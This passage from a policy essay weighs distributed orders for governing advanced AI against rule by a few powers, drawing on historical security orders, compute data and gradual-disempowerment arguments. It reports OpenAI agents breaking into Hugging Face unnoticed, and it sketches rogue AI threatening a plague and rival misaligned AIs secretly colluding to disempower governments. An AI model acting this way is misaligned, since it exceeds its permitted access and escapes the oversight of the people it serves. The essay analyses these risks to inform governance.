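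Researchers could also make conditional promises to one another. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a coordinated work stoppage, starting with a survey of whether staff at the leading labs would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge. If a pledge took effect only after, say, half of a lab's researchers had signed, the first person to sign would not risk stopping work alone. The pledge would give employees some power over a company whose leaders want to race, but it would be less effective where AI does most of the research or where the government can punish people for refusing to work.

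These promises are hardest to get from whoever is ahead. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said of wider cooperation, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

### A distributed order or rule by a few powers?

Pledges and lawsuits do little to restrain a government that believes it can win, so a distributed plan may have to fall back on sabotage. The resulting order might not be very distributed.

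Under MAIM, no single great power rules the others. The United States and China could each wreck the other's AI project, but neither could impose its own superintelligence on the other. If both could interfere and neither could escape interference, neither would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

The order would be very different for everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They worry more about the public release of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction than about a rival superpower stealing it, and they advise companies to protect their models against terrorists without trying to secure them against a superpower's spies. Such a plan could allow many harmless open-weight models, but it rules out Naam's goal of broad access to the most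 capable AI.

If Washington and Beijing agreed that a project in a country such as Brazil or Kenya was destabilising, they could destroy it, and that country could not do the same to them. They might also call a project dangerous because it threatened their commercial lead. Buterin complains that AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. A pact between two governments to police everyone else would be a small coalition, even if its members were hostile to each other.

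Mutual sabotage therefore distributes control among the powers that can carry it out, but lets those powers rule everyone else. Its supporters can reply that the great powers already dominate nuclear policy, and that a world with two or three dominant powers is safer from tyranny than a world with one. The second point holds only while those powers remain rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could eventually build joint "off-switches" for AI projects. This would make sabotage less likely to start a war, but if the great powers controlled the switches together, their coalition would be a securing actor. Smaller states would have more protection if they had a vote on what counts as a dangerous project, their own inspectors, and a way to challenge an attack afterwards.

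## How have security orders worked without a ruling power?

Small groups of great powers have checked one another and policed everyone else before. States have never had a government above them, yet they have sometimes kept the peace for decades, and people have run other shared systems with no one in charge. These cases are the closest thing we have to evidence about whether a distributed exit could last.

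### Four explanations of order without a ruler

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a balance of power forms without anyone designing it. Every state wants to survive, and none can rely on a higher authority for protection. When one grows strong enough to threaten the rest, they build up their armies or form alliances against it. The theory explains why no state has conquered all the others, but a balance of power doesn't guarantee peace or the survival of every state. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland's territory among themselves between 1772 and 1795, partly to keep the balance between them.

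Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation could continue after a dominant state declines, because international institutions are easier to maintain than to create. Others expected conflict to follow. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016), he described the position the United States had lost as the ability to make and enforce the rules of the world economy.

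He borrows an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, and both gain without an authority ordering anything. This works only if legal rights are clear, everyone has full information and bargaining costs nothing, and world politics meets none of these conditions.

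International institutions partly make up for the lack of a ruling power. They define what counts as cheating, collect information about who cheats and bring the same officials together year after year. They leave punishment to the members, so enforcement is "neither swift nor certain", as Keohane admits. His evidence comes mostly from trade and money, where a cheated country loses some income and can retaliate later.

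Daniel Deudney is more interested in deliberate design. His book *Bounding Power* belongs to a republican tradition that fears despotism at home as much as attack from abroad. He coined the word "negarchy" for an order based on mutual restraint, in which members can block one another but none can command the rest. Craninckx (2023), in *A More Perfect Union*, quotes his definition: "the arrangement of institutions necessary to prevent simultaneously anarchy and hierarchy." Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, admired the theory but complained that Deudney never makes clear how the world would reach such an order without a great deal of violence or a rigid hierarchy.

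The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied much smaller orders. *Governing the Commons* (1990) examines villages that shared pastures, forests or irrigation water, in some cases for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed each family to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. Everyone could count cows, and the official who fined cheats kept half of the money. Ostrom found that arrangements which lasted tended to share eight features:

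- The group knows who belongs to it and what they share.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most of the people who have to follow the rules can help change them.
- Monitors watch what people do, and answer to the group.
- A first offence brings a mild penalty, and repeated offences bring heavier ones.
- Members can settle disputes cheaply.
- Outside governments let the group run its own affairs.
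- Large systems consist of small groups nested within larger ones.

Mild first penalties keep people from leaving over one mistake, but they make sense only if the group can survive the first offence. Most of Ostrom's villages also lay within states that kept out armed strangers, so they governed themselves without having to provide all of their own protection.

### Five orders compared

| Order | Who could break it | How others noticed | Who responded | How long it lasted | How it ended or nearly did |
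|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe | Any of five great powers | Ambassadors' reports and troop movements | The other great powers | From 1815 to 1853, or to 1914 by a looser definition | The Crimean War, then the First World War |
| American union | Any state or group of states | Public laws and declarations | Congress, the president and other states' militias | From 1787 to 1861 | The Civil War |
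| Nuclear deterrence and non-proliferation | A nuclear state by attacking, or any other state by building a bomb | Early-warning systems, inspectors, satellites and spies | The victim of an attack, or the great powers if a new state sought the bomb | Since the 1940s, with a treaty since 1970 | Crises and false alarms |
| Montreal Protocol | Any country making banned chemicals | Trade records and air samples | The other members, through aid and trade limits | Since 1989 | Illegal production in China after 2012 |
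| Internet security | Almost anyone online | Engineers, researchers and users | Response teams, network operators and software companies | Since 1988 | A hidden backdoor in 2024 |

### The Concert of Europe

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed in 1815, after defeating Napoleon, to consult one another about threats to the peace, and they admitted France three years later. This arrangement, the Concert of Europe, had no court, army or permanent staff. Its main rule was that no great power should change the map of Europe without the consent of the others. A breach was hard to hide, because armies took weeks to assemble and foreign ambassadors were stationed in every capital.

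Belgium was the Concert of Europe's greatest success. When the Belgians revolted against the Dutch king in 1830, the five powers opened a conference in London. The Dutch army invaded the following year, a French army drove it out, and Britain then pressed the French to leave. France could have tried to keep part of the country but gave way, and in 1839 the powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. Any of them could have started a general war over Belgium, but each preferred a settlement that kept the others from taking it.

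Historians disagree about how long the Concert lasted. Some think it failed in the 1820s, when Britain objected to sending armies against liberal revolts. The historian Paul Schroeder, cited in *The Philadelphian system* (Deudney 1995), said the Crimean War destroyed it. That war began after Russia occupied two Ottoman provinces in 1853, and it killed roughly 600,000 people, mostly through disease. But the powers met again in Berlin in 1878 and made Russia surrender much of what it had just won from the Ottomans. Consultation had always depended on every power preferring a conference to a fight. In July 1914 Britain proposed another conference, Germany refused, and within days most of the great powers were at war.

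For anyone outside the five great powers, the Concert did have rulers. Austrian troops crushed a revolution in Naples in 1821, and French troops did the same in Spain in 1823. Poland remained divided throughout. The arrangement restrained the great powers partly by letting them manage everyone else, and mutual sabotage of AI projects might work in a similar way.

### The American union before 1861

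Deudney argues that from 1787 to 1861 the United States was something between a state in the usual sense and a system of independent states. The union had no monopoly on legitimate violence, but its members had given up too much autonomy to count as independent. He calls this arrangement the Philadelphian system and treats it as a working example of negarchy.

The American states kept their own militias, and even in 1860 the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rose against a whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington had to call up militiamen from several states to suppress the revolt. In 1832 South Carolina declared a federal tariff void and prepared to resist by force. President Jackson threatened to send troops, Congress lowered the tariff, and South Carolina backed down. States that defied the union did so in public, so detecting defiance was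 never a problem.

The union also had to maintain a balance between slave states and free states. Congress often admitted new states in pairs, for example Maine and Missouri in 1820 and 1821, so that neither side would control the Senate. This broke down as the country grew. California joined as a free state in 1850 with no slave state to match it, and Minnesota and Oregon followed later in the decade. Deudney notes that the South then seemed unable to recover its position without expanding into the Caribbean. Eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861, and the war that followed killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

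Craninckx recounts that the federal government asserted its authority over the states after the war, and the country came to look more like a European state. An order designed to avoid a strong centre had ended by creating one. A distributed AI order could end the same way, with a securing actor that takes over during the emergency and stays.

Seventy years is a respectable record, but the conditions were favorable. The states shared a language and a legal tradition, and an ocean separated them from the strongest armies of the time. Deudney himself says the system owed something to its time and place. Peace among the states also rested on a bargain to leave slavery alone, under which about four million people were enslaved by 1860. A security order can therefore restrain its members well and still be terrible for people who have no vote in it.

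### Nuclear weapons

The first plan for controlling nuclear weapons did have a securing actor. In early 1946, a group advising the American government proposed an international agency that would control atomic materials and inspect every country, with the United States gradually handing over its own facilities and knowledge. According to Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, the plan failed because American leaders feared that the Soviet Union would secretly build a bomb after the United States had given up its own, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was too weak.

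The version that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations that June was even harder for Moscow to accept. Under it, the United States would surrender nothing until full inspections were in place, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Since the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, it would have been the first target. Stalin assumed that whoever staffed the agency would run it, and in 1946 only the United States could have staffed it. Two governments that had just won a war together could not agree on an enforcer, because each thought a single successful violation might be decisive.

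Deterrence took the agency's place. Craig argues that institutions constrain the nuclear states no more now than they did sixty years ago, and that these states hold back because they fear retaliation. Waltz welcomed this, believing that there would never be war in a world full of nuclear-armed states because the consequences would be obvious to everyone. But in 1999 India and Pakistan fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. The fighting stayed limited, so it supports the weaker claim that nuclear weapons make leaders careful.

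Deterrence has also come close to failing by accident, in incidents where individual officers made decisions that were not part of any theory of deterrence. In October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

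The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the risk had been 1% every year, the world would still have had about a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, deals with the other way to break the order, which is to build a bomb. Since 1970 it has allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire them, and in return gets access to peaceful nuclear technology. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade. Today nine do:

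- The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are the five that the treaty recognises.
- India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.
- North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them, and three former Soviet republics gave up the weapons left on their soil. This went much better than most people expected, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not achieve it alone. International inspectors check the sites that governments declare, but Iraq ran a secret programme elsewhere, and they learned its size only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

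A few powerful states have done most of the enforcement of nuclear non-proliferation. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their nuclear weapons programmes, and it promised to defend many of its allies so that they wouldn't need their own weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but each of the five recognised nuclear states can veto them. Craig describes non-proliferation as existing nuclear states preventing others from getting nuclear weapons, with no intention of disarming themselves. That fairly describes how the system has worked, although many non-nuclear states also feel safer when their neighbours have no bomb.

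For this reason, non-proliferation is weak evidence that a plan with no enforcer would work. It better supports the idea that a few rivals can enforce a rule that suits them all. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War.

Even that common interest looks shaky in 2026. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February. The NPT's review conference ended in May without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that it deadlocked over a single regional issue, this time Iran, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The NPT itself remains in force. Keohane's theory would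 predict this, because members would find it very hard to negotiate a new treaty.

Deudney hopes that arms control could grow strong enough for every state to depend on it, without becoming a world government. Craig replies that nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so a body able to stop every cheat would need much of the power of a state. For now, only the United States could supply that power, and Russia and China would not accept this. The reply is persuasive, but it is as much a problem for Craig's own solution, because he thinks only a world state can end the danger for good and accepts that states will not submit to one that a rival effectively controls.

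### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful environmental treaty ever made. Governments signed it in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. Production of CFCs has almost ended, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

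The treaty made staying outside less attractive. Members could not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined, so a country that refused lost those members as customers and suppliers. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid for by richer members covered much of the cost of new equipment. The arrangement resembled Keohane's example of a laundry paying a factory to stop polluting, with an institution making the bargain possible.

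Penalties for breaking the Montreal Protocol's rules were mild at first, as Ostrom would recommend. In 1995, Russia said it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports, and donors helped pay to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs around the end of 2000. Harsher penalties might have driven Russia out of the treaty.

A more serious breach came to light in 2018, when scientists who sample the atmosphere reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Investigators found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted using it, and measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Scientists could measure the emissions in the atmosphere, so nobody had to trust the figures that governments reported.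 The breach went unnoticed for about six years, but in that time it set back the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

The United States led the push for the treaty, especially at the start, and members of Congress threatened trade restrictions on countries that did not limit CFCs. DuPont, an American company and the largest producer, dropped its opposition as it developed substitutes it could sell. American leadership mattered less once the rules existed, because profitable substitutes gave companies little reason to cheat. An agreement to do without the most capable AI would lack this advantage, because the obvious substitute is a less capable AI.

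### Internet security

No government runs the whole internet. Engineers agree on its technical standards in voluntary groups, above all the Internet Engineering Task Force, which decides by "rough consensus" and cannot force anyone to adopt its standards. In November 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers then online. The American defence department responded by funding the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Companies, universities and governments now have hundreds of such teams, which warn one another about attacks.

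Voluntary standards work best where ignoring them hurts whoever ignores them. A network that uses its own way of addressing messages can't reach anybody. Keohane similarly distinguishes problems of pure coordination, where nobody gains by deceiving the others, from problems where cheating benefits the cheater. Security problems are often of the second kind. In 2008 Pakistan's main telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country and mistakenly told the rest of the internet to send it YouTube's traffic. The site was unreachable in much of the world for about two hours, until engineers elsewhere worked around the false directions. Network operators could have filtered out such errors, but many hadn't bothered, since filtering mostly protects other people.

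A handful of companies can punish a security breach. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose certificates browsers used to verify that websites were genuine. The hackers forged certificates for Google and others, and someone used them to spy on about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. After a user there reported a browser warning, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla made their browsers reject DigiNotar's certificates. DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks, without having been tried in court, because these private companies had so many users that it could not survive losing their trust.

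Some of the most important work still depends on luck and unpaid labour. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years helping the tool's overworked volunteer maintainer, and used the trust he earned to plant the backdoor. The code was public, but for weeks nobody who read it had caught the problem. Freund found it before most systems had installed the compromised version.

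### Why AI is a harder case

Convergence Analysis points out that people can copy a trained AI model. A thief who steals one has the finished product, whereas someone who steals the plans for a bomb still needs enriched uranium. Controls on chips could slow the training of new models, but they do much less about a model that is already circulating.

AI development is also harder to see. The Concert's ambassadors could watch armies gather, satellites can spot many nuclear facilities, and CFC-11 left traces in the air. But from outside, a data centre training a forbidden model may look just like one serving customers, and the important discovery might be an idea that fits in a short document. Sometimes even the owner doesn't notice what its systems are doing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI missed it for about a week.

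Governments were the main parties to four of these orders, and they could regulate the companies that made CFCs. In AI, private companies build the most capable systems, sometimes with little outside oversight. Google and Mozilla's rejection of DigiNotar shows that companies can discipline one another quickly. But they gave up very little by rejecting a small Dutch firm, whereas an AI lab would have to act against a direct competitor that might also be its supplier or customer. Restraint also means giving up more than it did with nuclear weapons because, as Convergence Analysis notes, a bomb has one purpose, while advanced AI could also improve medicine and make businesses more productive.

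A lead in AI may compound, unlike the American lead in atomic weapons. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that it use this advantage to force the others to disarm, but it did not, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Having bombs had not sped up American physicists' research. If AI speeds up AI research, as the dominance doctrine assumes, rivals might not have four years to catch up.

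On the other hand, Convergence Analysis says that AI can strengthen defences, whereas a nuclear weapon can only deter an attack. It adds that a government building a nuclear weapon had little reason to fear that the weapon would escape and turn on its owners. With AI, that fear could make restraint easier, if leaders believed the danger was real.

The biggest difference between these orders and one for AI is how much failure each could survive. Europe's powers met again after the Crimean War. The United States survived its Civil War, although the Philadelphian system did not. The ozone layer could absorb six years of cheating, and the internet has recovered from every worm and forged certificate so far. Non-proliferation survived North Korea getting nuclear weapons, because a few bombs in one more country did not give that country control over the rest. If cheating on AI produced a superintelligence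 nobody could stop, there would be no chance to renegotiate, repair the damage or fix the software.

Of the five orders, only nuclear deterrence has had to avoid its worst failure every time. It has done so thus far with nine states, most of which know roughly what weapons the others have. At least once, it depended on an officer who doubted his computer's warning of an attack. An AI order without a ruling power might have to do as well with many more actors, most of them harder to monitor.

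## Can a balance of power last while AI improves quickly?

Nuclear arsenals grew over decades, which gave governments time to notice a rival pulling ahead. A balance among AI developers would have to hold while the technology changed every few months, and AI may soon speed up its own development.

### Copying a rogue's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives the best-developed argument that a balance of power could last. Suppose rogue AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people with loyal AI control the rest. Those people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the rogue AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the rogue AI can, then by symmetry each group has the same expected share of the future as the rogue AI, so people keep 99% of it on average.

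The strategy-stealing assumption is that people can copy whatever works. If a rogue AI makes a fortune from a new kind of factory, loyal AI can build the same factory and pay the profits to the AI's owners. The name comes from a proof about board games in which an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

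The 99% is only an average. If the contest ends with a single winner, then by the same symmetry the rogue has a 1% chance of taking everything, and one such contest every decade would add up to a risk of nearly 10% over a century. The argument is also reassuring only if people start with most of the world's resources. If rogue AI already controlled most of them, people could copy its methods perfectly and still keep only a minority share.

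Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. Some of them, such as the drift of human values over the very long term, have little to do with the next few years. He thinks the most important is that alignment may be too difficult. If every sufficiently powerful AI ends up with aims of its own, people can't copy the strategy of building one, because the AI they build won't serve them.

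Human fragility matters almost as much. People need food, clean air and healthy bodies, and an AI doesn't, so it could threaten to release a plague and people would have no equivalent threat. A clever argument may also change a person's aims more easily than an AI's. Finally, a rogue AI may be willing to risk destroying the world for a bigger share of it, which would give it options that careful actors could copy only by taking the same risk.

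A distributed plan worsens one of the exceptions, disunity. A rogue AI can act as one agent, while the other 99% belongs to companies and states that compete, keep secrets from one another and sometimes fight. The AI could sell its help to one side in a war and end up stronger than either side.

People also spend much of their resources on living well now, whereas an AI could invest everything in the future. Christiano thinks this might give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic argument. A difference in growth rates is more serious because it compounds. Suppose loyal AI systems wait for a person to approve each important decision, so their owners' resources double every two years while a rogue AI's double every year. A rogue that starts with 1% of the total has half after about 13 years. If the doubling times are two months and one month instead, it has half after about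 13 months.

### When a few months become a large lead

An AI that is perfectly loyal to one company can also upset the balance. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. The gap hardly matters now, because their models are fairly interchangeable. But once AI does most AI research and makes it much faster, a lead of a few months will amount to far more progress.

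If capability doubles every D months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader's AI is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival's. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader's AI 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles yearly, and 64 times as capable if it doubles monthly.

| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
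| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 8 months | 1.6 | 6 | 256 |

"Capability" here could mean the amount of research an AI system does in a day. The number 64 only illustrates how the gap grows, because nobody knows how much capability a company needs to overpower a rival.

The gap would open quickly. Suppose the leader's capability goes from doubling every year to doubling every month, and its rival follows the same path six months behind. The leader is more than nine times as capable after three months and 64 times as capable after six. It keeps that 64-fold lead until its progress slows. If it returns to yearly doubling, perhaps because it needs more chips for its experiments, the rival nearly catches up within six months.

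The balance could therefore recover from a short burst of progress, unless the leader uses its advantage first. Hacking and persuasion are more dangerous during a short lead than new missiles, which still have to be built in a factory even if an AI can design them in an afternoon. Cotra also stresses that the outcome depends on how fast AI improves after it matches human researchers. She thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead at that point would soon have vastly more powerful AI than any competitor. Police forces and armies might then have to rely on that company's AI to protect them from the same AI.

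The obvious response is to keep several companies level. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and warns that "a tighter race means less slack to do alignment and control". If a lab's lead shrinks from six months to a week, so does the time it can spend on safety without falling behind. This is a problem for distributed plans because narrowing the gap makes it harder for one company to dominate but more likely that some company's AI escapes control. An agreement to slow down would ease both risks, but it would again be vulnerable to cheating.

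She is interested in two other remedies. Governments could require companies to sell outsiders any model that they use internally, so that no company could keep a secret workforce of superhuman AIs. They could also require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to give a model a secret loyalty. A third party would have to verify compliance with both requirements.

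The first remedy conflicts with giving defenders a head start. If Anthropic had had to sell Mythos Preview to everyone from the first day, attackers could have bought it at the same time as the banks. Customers would also depend on the seller's computers, and the seller might charge so much that hardly anyone could use the model at scale. The rule would still help by revealing how capable the company's best AI is.

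The second remedy depends on who controls the law. A commenter on Cotra's essay thinks it much more likely that the American government will partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, and that the executive branch will decide much of what their models should obey. In that case, law-abiding AI would restrain a president only if the law did and someone other than the president interpreted it.

### Who has the computing power

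Companies and states need chips to train AI and run copies of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
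| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 28% of the five companies' total computing power, less than three times SpaceXAI's share. That is a fairly even split, but these numbers go out of date quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget.

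Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Some of these five companies rent capacity to their competitors, and SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Such ties give rivals a reason to stay on good terms, but an owner could also weaken a competitor by ending its lease.

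Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier developers. That computing power is a useful reserve for a distributed plan, since universities, hospitals and ordinary companies could run defensive AI on it. It is also the capacity a leading lab could most easily buy if its models became valuable enough.

The balance between countries is much less even. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggling supplied about a third of China's total through 2025. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will probably produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

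*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. China's range of developers makes it hard for an outsider to stop Chinese AI by disabling one company. But the six leading Chinese AI firms earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have much less money for computing.

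### How far behind the others are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about three to eight months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the best-known American alternative in the comparison, 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects averages of about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a gap of about eight months when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

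Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

In hacking, open-weight models' lag behind frontier models seems to have shrunk. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models in general could fall up to nine months behind as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on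 distillation (training one model on another's answers).

For now, which estimate is right hardly matters. If capability doubles every year, a three-month lag means a 1.2-fold gap in capability, and an eight-month lag means a 1.6-fold gap. If capability doubled every month, the same lags would mean 8-fold and 256-fold gaps. All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, so they understate a lab's lead if it is already using a better model internally. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption with unreleased models, which shows that internal models can matter a great deal.

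Even if the lag between them were small, the United States and China would not be equal. People can download a model's weights in an afternoon, but they still need data centres to run it. If both countries had exactly the same model and used it in proportion to their share of computing power, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Naam thinks AI is less prone to monopoly than operating systems because users can switch easily. That view has held up so far, as several companies have stayed close in capability for years and free models follow within months.

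A market is a natural monopoly when one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. High fixed costs and low running costs make this more likely. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but serving customers is expensive too. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to running its products, so a company with twice as many users needs far more chips. This leaves room for competitors, at least while there is enough money for several rounds of training.

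Naam's argument is weaker once AI does the research. A company could then gain its advantage from its own models without attracting any new customers. Its best strategy might even be to stop selling and use all its chips for research. The market figures from 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence about that situation, because a market can look competitive right up until one company stops needing customers.

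Hardware is already closer to the kind of concentration Naam fears. Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and anyone who wants to run a powerful open-weight model at large scale will probably rent from one of them. Wide access to models reduces the risk of a monopoly on knowledge much more than the risk of a monopoly on hardware.

### When rival AIs cooperate with each other

A balance between groups of people protects them only if each group controls its own AI. Cotra imagines American and Chinese armies that each depend on AI for defense against the other. Developers in the two countries probably train their systems in broadly similar ways, so both systems could become severely misaligned. The systems might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. Each could take half of the world, which would leave it better off than if it had stayed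 obedient.

From outside, the balance would look stable until it failed. Each government would see a rival with equally good AI and conclude that neither could win. A government might even give its own AI more authority because its rival was doing the same.

The danger depends on how correlated the failures of different AI systems are. Suppose four powers each have an AI system with a 10% chance of being misaligned. All four are misaligned in one case in 10,000 if the chances are independent, but in one case in ten if the cause is a flaw in a training method they share. Distillation may increase the correlation, because a model trained on a competitor's answers could pick up some of its faults. Thousands of products built on one open-weight model may be no more diverse than a single product.

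Collusion would not be easy for the AIs either. They would have to find each other, communicate secretly, and trust each other to keep the bargain. An AI that preferred a small certain reward to a large uncertain one might report the plot to its owners. Developers can make conspiracy harder by using different training methods, limiting contact between rival systems, and having people or simpler programs check messages between them. Armies will be tempted to remove these checks, because an AI that waits for a person to read its messages may lose to one that doesn't.

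### A balance that leaves people out

People could lose power without any AI conspiring against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers willing to follow orders. If AI can do all of this work better and more cheaply, the powerful lose most of their practical reasons to care what people want.

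Competition pushes companies and states to hand decisions to AI. A company that insists on human oversight will decide more slowly than one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officers may fall behind a state that doesn't. Suppose one of ten equal companies removes its human checks and then grows 10% a year faster than the others. Its share of the market rises from 10% to about 43% in twenty years, even if every other company keeps its promise to leave people in charge. In practice, most would copy it long before then.

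A state that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens' taxes less, and it can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could become just as independent of its people. Elections might continue, but AI systems would draft the laws, advise the politicians and run the police. Strikes would achieve little, and surveillance could stop a protest before it began.

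Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and culture can harm one another as easily as they can provide the correction people usually hope for. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Using a healthy institution to restrain another can also weaken the healthy one, and all of them face the same pressure to replace people. A country might tax AI companies to support its citizens, but those companies would then have both the money and a strong reason to lobby against the tax.

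Losing human control through competition is a more serious problem for distributed plans than for most others. Many AI-run companies and states could compete as equals, and so satisfy every test of a balance of power, while people lost control of all of them. Greater equality might speed up this loss, because a struggling competitor is under more pressure than a secure monopolist to replace inefficient human officials. A singleton that cared about people could stop the competition, but it would bring all the dangers of having one actor in control.

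Supporters of distributed plans have some good replies. People can own shares in AI companies, and voters can pass laws that require human judges and soldiers while they still have the power. The outcome also isn't inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because if millions of people lost their incomes, falling sales and political unrest might interrupt AI development long before the process was complete.

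Those replies make gradual disempowerment less certain, but none of them depends on the balance of power. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and that aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions isn't enough. A perfectly obedient AI helps its owner compete, and that competition pushes people out.

### AI-enabled coups

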